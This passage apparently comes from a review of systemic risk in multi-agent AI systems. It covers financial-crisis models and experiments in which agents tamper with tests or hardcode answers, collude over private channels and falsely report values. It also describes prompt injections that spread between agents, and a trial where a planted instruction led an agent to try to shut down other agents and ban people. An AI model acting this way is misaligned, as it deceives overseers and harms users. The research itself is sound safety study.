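Agents that try to correct a disturbance can make it worse if they act on old information. For example, agents controlling household batteries might try to keep demand on a power grid at a target. If demand jumps to 100 units above the target and the agents remove 80% of the excess they see in each cycle, then with current readings the excess falls from 100 to 20 to 4 and soon disappears.

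If the readings are two cycles old, the agents do nothing at first because they still see normal demand. They then remove 80 units three times because their readings keep showing the original excess. Demand falls to 156 below the target before they see any shortage. Their late response to the shortage then sends demand to 215 above the target, and the swings keep growing.

With a two-cycle delay, the swings fade only if the agents remove less than about 62% of the visible excess per cycle. With a ten-cycle delay, the limit is about 15%. Speeding up the agents without speeding up their data therefore makes the problem worse. If readings take a minute to arrive, agents that act once a minute are one cycle behind and can remove almost all of the excess each time. Agents that act once a second are 60 cycles behind and must remove less than 2.6% each time.

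Darius and colleagues suggest that herding by trading agents could cause volatility in a smart grid. Delay could cause such volatility even if every agent were trying to keep the grid stable.

### Tight coupling and interactive complexity

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow studied a related problem in industrial systems such as nuclear power stations. He asked why some had serious accidents even with well-trained staff and many safety devices, and pointed to tight coupling and interactive complexity. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows quickly from another, with little slack or chance to pause. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see.

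In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open, but an indicator light led operators to think it had closed. They misread what was happening in the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water it needed. The problem kept getting worse while they tried to work it out.

Tight coupling leaves people less time to respond to a problem, and interactive complexity makes it slower for them to notice the problem and decide what to do. Networks of AI agents can easily have both properties. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, warns of decisions that make sense locally but contradict one another across the network, and of disturbances that spread before anyone detects them. By contrast, Perrow classes universities as complex but loosely coupled, so a problem such as a muddled timetable can usually wait a few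 days to be fixed.

Perrow thought that a complex, tightly coupled system would have serious accidents sooner or later, whatever its operators did. Tight coupling requires central control and rehearsed responses, but complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, and he saw no good way to have both. Adding safety devices can also create new interactions. Other researchers objected that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and tightly coupled yet have few serious accidents, which they credited to training, backup and a habit of reporting small errors. Their examples suggest accidents are not inevitable, but those organisations developed their practices over many years with equipment that changed slowly. Perrow also gave no precise way to measure either property, so his account is more useful for identifying systems that deserve attention than for predicting how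 often they will fail.

### A model of AI and financial crises

In a bank run or a market panic, people rush to get out because they expect others to do the same. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses game theory to analyze how AI would change such events. In its model, many investors each decide whether to stay or to run, by selling or withdrawing money. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run exceeds θ, the financial system's resilience.

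Running pays nothing. Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis, with b larger than c. Each investor has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the system's resilience, θ, and runs if that estimate falls below a threshold. An investor exactly at the threshold treats every share of others running, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. The chance of avoiding a crisis is then θ, so staying is worth θb − c on average. This is zero when θ equals c/b, and a crisis occurs whenever θ is lower. If staying costs 3 and pays 10, for example, the system fails when its resilience is below 0.3.

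Danielsson and Uthemann then examine three features of AI, starting with better information. More accurate private estimates do not move the threshold, but they lead fewer investors to run by mistake above it and nearly all to run below it.

AI systems may also rely on the same information. Financial firms buy data from the same few vendors and may adopt similar models. When a shared signal is accurate enough compared with private ones, investors can use it to coordinate without communicating. The same underlying conditions can then lead to calm or a run, depending on what investors expect of one another.

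To represent speed, Danielsson and Uthemann assume that AI investors always succeed when they try to run, while human investors succeed only with probability p because they are slower. If μ is the share of investors that are AI, the threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b) · [(1 − μ)p + μ].

If c/b stays at 0.3 and people get out in time 60% of the time, the threshold is 0.18 with no AI investors, 0.24 when half are AI and 0.30 when all are. A system with a resilience of 0.2 would survive in the first case and fail in the other two. Slow human investors make failure less likely in this model, since they have less reason to run if they may not get out.

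Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that crises will become faster and more severe, and that runs which once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours. The greater severity follows fairly directly from their model, in which more investors run together and previously safe conditions become unsafe. The model's equations do not include time, so the prediction of faster crises rests on the separate and reasonable argument that AI can trade more quickly and that whoever sells first gets the best price.

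They add that firms will come to trust AI because it performs well on routine decisions, then rely on it in a crisis, when past data are least useful. Firms may promise to keep people in charge, but a competitor that removes them can act sooner.

Their proposals would mostly help the authorities respond faster. Central banks and regulators would build their own AI systems, probably with private partners, and link them directly to financial firms' systems. An authority could then query the firms' systems about how they would react to a planned intervention, feed the combined answers back to them, and repeat the process until it could see the likely result. Firms would register the AI they use for critical functions, and could also help train shared models without handing over confidential data.

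Emergency lending that starts automatically when prices fall by a set amount is the proposal that most directly addresses response time. It removes the delay while officials decide and could prevent some runs from starting. If investors know that support will arrive after a certain fall, they have no reason to coordinate on a strategy that pays off only if prices fall further. Danielsson and Uthemann are less confident in the trading halts used against today's algorithms, since AI may anticipate them.

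Direct links between AI systems would give errors another route to spread. If an authority's AI used the same underlying model as the banks' AI, it might miss the same warning signs.

### When fast agents calm a system

Speed can help as well as harm. In a loop with a gain of 0.8, a disturbance shrinks to a thousandth of its size in about 31 cycles, which takes 31 days at one cycle a day and 31 seconds at one a second. Fast agents that correct mistakes can therefore end a disturbance before people notice it, and slowing them down would make it last longer.

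Agents tend to stabilize a system when they respond to what something is worth instead of copying one another. To do this, they also need up-to-date information, different views and enough money or spare capacity to absorb a shock. In a market, these conditions lead some agents to buy while others sell. The stabilizing effect weakens when agents share a signal, gain by moving first or run out of capacity together. In the 2010 flash crash, for instance, trading algorithms added to the fall in prices by cutting back their trading at the same time.

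The same agents can calm small disturbances and amplify large ones. Suppose trading agents buy when a price dips, but have to sell if their losses pass a limit. Each cycle of trading might multiply a fall of less than 5% by 0.8 and a larger fall by 1.3. A 4% fall would then shrink to about 1% in six cycles, while a 6% fall would grow to about 22% in five. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI in finance to have a similar effect, making ordinary days calmer and extreme ones worse. If so, data from years of calm trading would be of little use for predicting how the agents would behave in a crisis, because it would mostly cover their response to small shocks.

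Language-model agents may also be worse than people at correcting a shared mistake. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had large groups of agents recommend unfamiliar songs. When agents could see how often others had recommended each song, some songs became runaway favourites, and their popularity had less and less to do with their appeal. The agents generally herded far more than people did, and their cascades were less able to correct themselves. The result may not carry over to trading, because an agent loses nothing by recommending a poor song, whereas a trading agent can profit by betting against a mistaken crowd. Still, the result is a reason to test whether a group of agents corrects itself, including after a large shock, before relying on its speed to keep a system stable.

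## Experiments on agents that break rules to meet their targets

To judge whether interaction makes agents cheat more, researchers need to know how often agents cheat when working alone. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, that rate was often well above zero.

### How often one agent cheats

Gomez tested coding agents on problems with faulty tests. Eight leading models attempted each of nine hard programming problems five times. The problems had valid solutions, but their checkers rejected some of these or relied on wrong data. Gomez counted a run as cheating if the agent edited the test files or wrote in an answer instead of computing it, even if its program later proved correct.

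With no safeguard, agents cheated in 85 of 360 runs (23.6%). They wrote in answers in 50 runs and tampered with the tests in 35. Agents almost never cheated on nine other problems with working checkers, so difficulty alone did not cause the cheating.

The 23.6% average covers only eight of the 14 models Gomez screened. Gomez dropped the other six because they cheated in less than 8% of runs. Counting all 14 equally would bring the average below 17%. The choice of problems mattered even more. Cheating rates ranged from 2.5% on one problem to 77.5% on another.

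Agents also cheated less when told not to. The baseline instructions did not prohibit cheating. Adding one sentence against it lowered the rate to 16.9%, and a written policy that named both tricks lowered it to 9.7%. The 9.7% figure is the best estimate here of how often agents break an explicit rule, as opposed to defeating the purpose of a test.

On ImpossibleBench, another coding benchmark, honest work cannot pass the tests. Gomez reports that leading models cheated on it up to 76% of the time, and that stronger models generally cheated more. The 76% figure is a maximum, so it is weak evidence of how often a typical model cheats. Gomez also cites the UK AI Security Institute, which found some cheating in every model it tested for hacking ability.

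*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests agents outside coding. It gives them ordinary instructions and a performance target that they can better meet by breaking a constraint. It checks whether agents break constraints they understand, to separate deliberate shortcuts from misunderstandings. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) write in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that leading models sometimes recognise that they are breaking a constraint and carry on.

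A model that does well on one safety benchmark may do badly on another. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four safety benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), which is no better than chance. Some disagreement is natural, since the benchmarks covered three different problems: carrying out harmful requests, obeying instructions hidden in data, and gaming a goal. Even so, a company could not rely on one benchmark's ranking to choose a safe model for a team of agents.

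### Impossible tasks and high pressure

One objection is that the experimenters cause the cheating, because an agent given an impossible task can pass only by cheating. A high cheating rate may therefore be due more to the task than to the agent.

The objection gives strong reason to doubt the size of the rates, but less reason to doubt that agents take shortcuts at all. An agent given an impossible task can still submit honest work and fail. In Gomez's trial, agents did not cheat in about three quarters of the baseline runs, and independent checks found a correct solution in about half of the runs. Gomez stresses that the problems were solvable and only the checkers were faulty. Faulty tests also occur by accident. OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation, which led to the attack on Hugging Face, contained tasks that were impossible as configured.

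Testing the effect of pressure requires a matched control. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) creates low-pressure and high-pressure versions of tasks with an explicit limit, such as a budget or a banned tool. In one set, the agent plays a medical assistant who is short of time. In a low-pressure example, the agent finds that it cannot finish the task within the limit and refuses to continue. The scoring also includes a category between refusal and violation, for cases where the agent knows that something is forbidden but starts looking for an exception. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) uses closely matching text and scoring, so it should not count as separate evidence.

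Because the task and the limit stay the same, this design can show whether pressure changes an agent's behaviour, but not how often real work creates that much pressure. A benchmark with a performance target has the same limitation, although its pressure is less artificial because companies routinely set such targets for people.

The agents in all these tests work alone, so none of the violations required interaction between agents. If a group of agents cheats at a similar rate on similar tasks, the simplest explanation is that its members would also cheat alone.

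### A private channel between two agents

Collusion is different because it takes at least two agents. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents (six per team in the published logs) a shared job, such as dividing up software tickets. Each agent knew its own skills and costs. The team scored best when its members chose different, important tickets that suited them.

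The experimenters then opened a private channel between two randomly chosen members. They neither told the pair to collude nor hinted at it, and they presented the channel in the same way as the public one. The control teams had the same task and prompts but no private channel. They tested nineteen models, each in ten matched pairs of set-ups.

Nakamura and colleagues measured collusion in two ways. First, they had another language model read the conversations and score them from 0 for no sign of collusion to 5 for clear collusion. The second measure used only the agents' choices. They calculated how much each agent could have gained by changing only its own choice, then compared the pair's average with that of the other agents. A pair had an advantage if its average was lower.

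The agents sounded more collusive with the private channel, which raised the conversation score by 0.51 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment did not show that the agents reliably acted on this talk to gain an advantage.

The abstract of *COLOSSEUM* makes the stronger claim that most models tend to collude when they get a private channel. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, but about half would show some rise by chance if the channel had no effect. The conversation score rose by a full point or more in only two models. That score is also ambiguous, because a 2 on one of its scales means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one published message from a private channel, an agent claims a task that suits it and suggests avoiding duplicates, as a good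 colleague would.

Nakamura and colleagues expanded the test of GPT-4.1 mini to 50 set-ups and found a gain in the pair's advantage that was unlikely to be chance. They call the finding exploratory. They had picked this model because its first results showed a large effect, and selecting a model this way tends to exaggerate the estimate. Larger models generally showed less of this behaviour in their choices than smaller ones, the opposite of the pattern on ImpossibleBench.

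But when the experimenters told the pair to maximise its joint reward, 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage, and the conversation score rose by at least one point for 15. Models can evidently collude when asked, but what they do without being asked is much less certain.

*COLOSSEUM* has no single-agent comparison, and none is possible for collusion itself. Its matched control shows that the channel caused the change in conversation, but not that secrecy was the reason, because the channel also gave the pair more room to talk. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge this. Giving the same two agents a second public channel would help separate the two explanations.

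### Fifteen ways for a group to fail

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on a much wider range of group failures. It covers fifteen risks, from sellers that keep prices high to teams that duplicate work, mostly with a handful of agents and three to ten runs per condition.

The experiment on false reports comes closest to a case of agents cheating to meet a target. A coordinator sent two drones to explore map cells worth between −1 and 2 points each. Only the first drone could see the values, and the second depended on its reports. Both drones had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own second.

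The first drone gave false values in all eight runs, for 72 of 128 cells (56%). In one round it reported a cell worth 2 as worth 0, and a cell worth 1 as worth 2. Its partner went to the second cell, which left the cell worth 2 free. The team earned 3 points, the same as it would have with honest reports, so putting the team's score first did not protect against this lie.

Some of the false values may have been mistakes. In another round the drone reported a hazard worth −1 as worth 1, which would have lost the team points if its partner had gone there. Huang and colleagues describe no version without the personal score, so readers can't tell lies from copying errors. The experiment shows what one agent does when another relies on it. The drone needed a partner to mislead, but that partner could have been a simple program or a person, so the result doesn't depend on two AI agents reacting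 to each other.

#### A shortage built into the rules

In another experiment, agents A, B and C queued for one processor. Each had a six-hour job and then a four-hour job, but the processor was cheap for only 20 hours, and none of them could afford to run a job at the later price. An agent that finished a job could move one of the others to the front of the queue. A moved C to the front in four of six trials and never moved B. It sometimes gave "Creating an ally" as its reason.

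When the favour was free, A and C tended to promote each other until both had finished and B had not. Huang and colleagues count this as monopolisation. But 20 hours were enough for only two agents to finish, and if the three had taken turns, their first jobs would have used 18 hours and none could have finished. B may have had a grievance about the alliance between A and C, but no other outcome would have served more agents. Charging $80 for the favour reduced the number of monopolisation failures, but it also left A as the only agent to finish.

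#### The one comparison with a single model

Only one of the fifteen tests compares a group with a single model. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o ambiguous requests, such as a trip to Springfield, a name several cities share. On its own, the model asked the user for clarification every time. They then used the same model for every role in a five-agent travel team and a three-agent trading team, with no instruction to ask about unclear requests. None of the agents they assessed asked for clarification. The teams picked one of the Springfields, or treated an unspecified trade as an order to buy.

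This is good evidence that the arrangement mattered, because the model could spot the problem. But there were only three repeats per condition, and the cause may not be interaction. The first agent in each team read the user's request before any other agent had contributed, and it didn't ask. Its role of turning the request into a plan or an order may have been enough to keep it from asking. A lone model with the same role would be a better control.

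The warehouse test, in which a picker fetched items and a packer shipped them, raises a similar doubt. Both agents earned points for completed jobs and lost points while idle, and the packer was faster, so it often ran out of work. The packer started picking in nine of ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but never with GPT-4o mini. The agents had job titles but no explicit order to stay in role, and helping a slower agent isn't obviously a fault. Huang and colleagues suggest that the idle penalty caused the switch, but they did not run the test without it.

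The remaining experiments vary in how much they need a group.

| Experiment | Agents and instructions | What the experimenters varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpopular tasks | Three reward-seeking agents share three required tasks, one each | How well the tasks pay | All three runs failed when two tasks paid badly |
| Shared computing power | Five agents request power from a server that cuts every share if the total is too high | Whether the agent's own quality or the limit comes first | Overuse in every version, worst when own quality came first |
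| Medical plan | Five agents work in sequence, and the third proposes a wrong plan | Whether the last two hear that the third is highly experienced | Wrong plan in 0 of 10 runs without this cue and 10 of 10 with it |
| Outdated trading order | Three agents protect a user's money first and follow the user's initial order second | The order and the later market news | Only 1 of 12 runs changed course early |
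| Hidden number | One agent tries to pass a number to another while a third blocks numerical content | Nothing | No success in 10 runs |

The computing test needs more than one agent, because each could request at most 8 of the server's 20 units and so could never overload it alone. The unpopular tasks also need a group, since each agent could take only one and had to leave the rest to others. Both are conflicts in Hammond and colleagues' sense, and no single-agent test would have revealed them.

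The medical and trading results might well appear with one agent. A single model could also defer to a wrong plan from a "highly experienced" doctor, and a single trader could keep following an order never to sell. The trading agents also obeyed a lower-ranked rule even though it hurt their main goal, which is evidence against the idea that agents will break any rule to meet a target. The failure to pass a hidden number is only mildly reassuring, because the test used GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model.

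Huang and colleagues argue that safeguards on individual agents cannot prevent these risks by themselves. They defend their design by saying that they fix the roles and goals and change only features of the interaction, such as a fee or a cue about authority. This is a sound way to test whether the fee or the cue matters, but establishing that the same model would behave well alone requires a single-agent comparison with the same information and instructions. Their claim about safeguards is convincing for the shared server but unproven for most of the other cases.

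### Agents that know they are being tested

All these results could be misleading if agents recognise a test and change their behaviour. The usual worry is that they behave better when they think someone is watching, which would make the measured rates of rule-breaking too low. But an agent might also break rules more often in a test because it believes nothing is at stake, so the results would overstate rule-breaking in real work.

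An agent that wrongly believes it is in a test can do harm it might otherwise have avoided. Gomez cites a review in which Anthropic found that its Claude models had compromised real production systems after dismissing, in their private reasoning, signs that the targets were real. The review concerns hacking evaluations, so its findings may not apply to agents that divide up tickets or pack boxes.

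Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may have been aware of being tested, and say that they did not measure this. They note that they modelled realistic interactions and let each conversation unfold instead of using a fixed set of questions, two practices that earlier work links to less awareness of testing. These are reasonable precautions, but without a measurement nobody knows how well they worked. Li and colleagues found that the realism of the test environment systematically affects how safe agents appear, which is a reason to distrust rates from more obviously artificial set-ups, such as the puzzle-like warehouse with two workers and a running penalty score.

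Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the rates themselves. If awareness of being tested lowers cheating equally with and without a private channel, the difference between the two is still informative. This no longer holds if the feature being varied reveals the test, as a private channel between two members of a cooperative team might. A model that recognised the set-up could avoid collusive choices for that reason alone. Researchers could check by varying how strongly the same task appears to be real, and running each version with and without the private channel.

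## Experiments and live trials on how errors and instructions spread between agents

One agent's mistake threatens a whole system only if it reaches other agents and they fail to correct it. Researchers have mostly measured this in small teams of agents that they build for a shared task, because they can then change which agents communicate and keep everything else the same. Evidence from open settings, where the agents belong to different people, is newer and harder to interpret.

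### Errors in a chain

In the simplest arrangement, each agent works from the previous agent's output. Hammond and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, repeatedly rewrite 100 articles, each time working from the last rewrite. The share of correct answers to questions about the articles fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

Losing only 6% or 7% of the surviving facts in each rewrite is enough to cause this decline. Newer models probably lose less per rewrite, but that only delays the decline. At 1% per rewrite, the same decline would take about 47 rewrites. Agents in a chain like this also can't restore the lost facts, because they can't see the original article.

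Teams that divide up a task have a related weakness. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that agents working on different subtasks provide no backup for one another. If each agent gets its part right 95% of the time, a report that needs five parts will have all five right only 77% of the time. Three agents that did the same part and took a vote would get that part right 99% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but it would take three times as much work.

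Agents working on the same question can talk one another out of the right answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which teams of agents estimated probabilities. Where agents criticised one another's estimates, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In a pipeline, later agents committed to a confident probability without checking that earlier ones had found real evidence. A team that sought consensus drifted towards the midpoint of its members' estimates. These cases illustrate how errors survive discussion, but with only one case per method, they can't show which method is worst.

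### How team structure changes error growth

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web browsing and software repair, in 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total budget of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

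| Structure | How the agents work | Average success rate | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work in parallel, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with one another | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator hands out the work and checks it | 46.3% | 4.4 |
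| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus some direct contact between agents | 45.2% | 5.1 |

Error amplification, in the last column, is an estimate from the agents' logs of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Independent teams had a value of 17.2, but their failure rate was only about 1.2 times that of single agents (63.0% of tasks against 53.4%). The other teams had almost the same failure rate as single agents. Once Kim and colleagues had taken other features of the teams into account, error amplification had no significant effect on success.

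The highest value also belongs to the one kind of team whose members never exchange messages. Because they cannot pass mistakes to each other, the team's poor results come from a lack of correction, not from contagion. The final step only joins the outputs together, which makes this a harsh test of parallel work. A majority vote might have done much better.

Checking reduced some errors. The rate at which agents left out something already established was 24.1% in independent teams, which was within the range for single agents, 11.2% in decentralised teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. But contact between agents also created errors that a single agent cannot make, such as misread messages and clashes over who does what. The rate of these errors was 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones, which have the most complicated rules for who talks to whom.

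The type of task mattered far more than these averages suggest. In financial analysis, where agents can study regulatory filings and news separately, a centralised team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. In a planning task in the game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, while every kind of team did worse, with success rates between 17.0% and 34.6%. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, which used tokens without bringing the wall closer to completion.

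The fixed budget partly explains this result. It averaged only 4,800 tokens per trial, and companies will often let a team of agents use far more. The finding that held up best under the statistical checks was that teams stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. If that is right, teams will be worth their extra risk on fewer tasks as models improve.

#### Whether a central agent contains errors or spreads them

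Findings on central control are mixed. *From Spark to Fire* tracked an error through teams with different structures and found that it quickly reached nearly every agent when the team had a hub or many links, but built up more slowly in decentralised teams. However, Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams amplified errors least, and *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* cites an experiment in which a hierarchy withstood deliberately faulty agents better than a flat discussion did.

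These results are compatible if the hubs did different jobs. An orchestrator that checks each worker's output can stop a mistake before other agents see it, whereas one that only relays messages sends the mistake to the whole team in one step. An error by the orchestrator is worse, because no worker has the job of checking it. A good test would plant the same error first in a worker and then in the hub, with and without checking. Until someone runs that test, operators can infer little about a team's safety from knowing that it is centralised.

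### What goes wrong inside teams

Cemri and colleagues (2025) instead read the logs of agent teams that had failed. Their taxonomy, MAST, lists 14 ways a team can fail. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes the data as more than 1,600 logs from seven popular frameworks for building such teams. Experts labelled only a small part of these by hand. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* gives the number as 150, while *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts the number behind the taxonomy at more than 200. The labels seem reliable, since Kim and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect.

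*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* reports that 41.8% of failures were specification problems, such as ambiguous prompts and badly defined roles. Another 36.9% were misalignment between agents, such as breakdowns in communication, and the remaining 21.3% were poor checking of the result. These are shares of the failures found, so they don't measure how often teams fail. They also don't show that interaction caused most of the failures, since an ambiguous prompt or a missing check can also make a lone agent fail.

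Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not remove these failures, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if it is badly structured. Results from Kim and colleagues partly support this. Stronger models did better in all their arrangements, but the wrong arrangement could cancel out the gain.

MAST covers teams that share a workspace and an orchestrator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different principals and keep their information private. Some of MAST's failures, such as a reset of the shared conversation, cannot occur in this setting because each agent has its own conversation, but new failures can. An agent may never discover that another has the ability it needs, or may discover it only if a description is worded the right way. Failing to ask for clarification also becomes more serious. A company that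 tests its agents only with each other will not find these problems until the agents work with those of other principals.

### Instructions that copy themselves

Errors spread between agents by accident, but an attacker can design an instruction to spread. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides text in something an agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent treats it as a command. If the command includes an instruction to pass the text on, each agent that obeys can infect others.

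Two papers established the idea that a malicious input can spread from agent to agent. *Agent Smith* (2024) reported that a single image could make one million simulated agents ignore their safety rules, with the infection growing exponentially. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) used text that replicated across agents much like a computer virus. They found that teams of agents were highly susceptible even when the agents did not share all their messages publicly.

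When an infection spreads exponentially, it takes only a little longer to reach a much larger population. Suppose agents talk in random pairs and an infected agent always infects its partner. The number infected doubles each round while most agents are still healthy, so the infection reaches a thousand agents in about 10 rounds and a million in about 20. Making the population 1,000 times larger adds only 10 rounds, because the time grows with the logarithm of the population. If only half of the meetings pass the infection on, it takes about 17 and 34 rounds instead. The last few healthy agents take a little longer to infect because infected agents increasingly meet one another.

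The calculation assumes that what works on one agent works on all of them, which is most plausible when they run on the same model. It also assumes that nobody cleans up the infection quickly enough to bring the branching number below 1.

More recent work suggests that most individual attacks fail, at least against a small team of agents. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tried 14 routes of attack on a system of six agents that resembled a commercial one. The attacks succeeded 31.2% of the time, and four changes to the system's design reduced this to 4.2%. However, an attacker can choose the best of the 14 routes and try repeatedly. At 4.2% per attempt, 16 independent attempts give a roughly 50% chance of at least one success. The result also concerns only one system, and its success rates do not measure how far an instruction spreads after an attack succeeds.

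### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a setting much closer to ordinary use. They gave each of six agents its own email account, a computer, lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

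People initiated most of the agents' actions. The agents could schedule their own work but rarely did so unless told to, and the scheduling software often failed. The trial is therefore better evidence of how agents respond to people and to one another than of what they would do without human direction.

#### A set of rules with a hidden editor

In the clearest case of a spreading instruction, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the document and later added instructions in the form of special holidays. When the researcher reminded Ash to check what day it was, Ash followed the instructions and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned.

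Ash then shared the link with another agent, Jarvis, although neither the researcher nor the document had told it to. This matters for systemic risk because the attacker gained a possible route to a second agent without doing anything more. Shapira and colleagues do not report that Jarvis acted on the rules or passed them on, so the case shows only a single transfer between agents.

Cruder attacks failed. A researcher tried to get an agent to post a fake system update telling other agents to send out information and spread a false warning. The researcher disguised the instructions as code and later put them in an image. The agent decoded the text, recognised its purpose and refused. It also refused more than 14 versions of a trick that used fake administrator tags.

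The difference may be that the fake update looked like an attack, whereas Ash had helped to write the constitution and had reason to trust it. If so, training agents to spot suspicious messages will do little to protect them when a source they already trust changes later.

#### A conversation that lasted nine days

Shapira and colleagues also tried to trap agents in endless exchanges, an idea they got from a false alarm. Some agents had seemed unable to stop answering each other, and their owner panicked and took down one of them, Flux. It later emerged that a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep them talking.

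The researchers then tried four ways of producing a real loop. In the first, they asked Ash to watch its files until nothing changed, and it sensibly stopped after about three minutes. In the second, checking a file also changed it, and Ash set up two background programs with no end point, then reported that it had finished. In the third, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a twin and began posting its source code to compare, but sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.

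Only the fourth attempt produced a long exchange. A researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a thought and a new question. They kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. They also designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for, and Flux set up a task to check for new messages indefinitely.

The agents did what the researcher told them, so the case is weak evidence that agents fall into loops by themselves. But neither agent stopped when the conversation was no longer useful. The loop used only about 6,700 tokens a day because each message produced one reply, a gain of 1. With three agents under the same instruction, each message would produce two replies, and the traffic would double every round. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents in working systems that includes runaway exchanges.

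#### Agents that correct or reassure each other

One agent's influence on another can improve or weaken security. Two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, each received a request from the same researcher to move a file. Doug refused and Mira agreed. Their owner later reminded them to deal with their emails, and both posted summaries of what they had done. Although nobody had told the agents to discuss security, Doug read Mira's summary and warned that the researcher was using the same approach on both of them. Mira accepted the warning and said it would refuse such requests in future.

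In another test, the same two agents gave each other false confidence. A researcher emailed them, pretending to be their owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents rightly refused to believe it. But they checked by asking the Discord account whether it was genuine, and an impostor would also have said yes. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as extra support, though it added none because both had relied on the same bad check.

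This is a correlated failure that interaction made harder to notice. Doug's earlier warning was useful because the two agents had judged the same request differently, and a second agent adds protection only when it might disagree with the first.

### Moltbook and the people behind its agents

Moltbook, a discussion site similar to Reddit but only for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and is the largest public meeting place for agents so far. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) contains 2.6 million posts by 175,886 agents, collected over 78 days. In the site's first days, agents seemed to found a religion, debate their own consciousness and declare humanity obsolete. Many people took this as a sign of what agents do when left together.

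Strong evidence contradicts Gautam and colleagues' description of the posts as the work of autonomous agents alone. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found the site's database unprotected. The site's claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, and anyone with access to the system could post as any agent.

Li used the timing of posts to try to separate what agents did on their own from what people told them to do. Most agents on the site wake at set intervals, typically of four hours or more, and decide whether to post. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, and a person who tells it to post immediately makes its posts less regular. Li measured this irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between each agent's posts by their average, so an agent whose gaps average four hours with a standard deviation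 of one hour scores 0.25.

Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classed as autonomous. Another 54.8% scored above 1 and were probably under human influence, and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six of the site's most famous phenomena to the first agents that posted about them. None started with a clearly autonomous agent. Four started with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, the site's design had encouraged one, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed.

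Post timing can mislead about whether an agent is autonomous. An agent that a person has instructed to promote a cryptocurrency every four hours will look autonomous, and an independent agent with an unreliable internet connection can look as if someone is steering it. Li found no link between the timing scores and signs of promotion in the posts, so the two measures do not confirm each other. A 44-hour shutdown provides better support for the method, because every agent needed a person to log it in again afterward. Agents that posted irregularly made up 87.7% of those that returned in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that irregular agents had attentive owners, but it does not show that the owners wrote their posts.

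The percentages are therefore rough, but the famous posts still seem to be poor evidence that agents develop shared goals when they meet.

On Moltbook, almost 94% of comments replied directly to a post instead of to another comment, and agents rarely responded to those that had responded to them. A post's distinctive features faded quickly in the replies. Their half-life was 0.72 levels of conversation in threads that autonomous agents started, which leaves about 38% after one reply, and 0.58 levels in threads that people started. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that much of the interaction may only superficially imitate human exchange.

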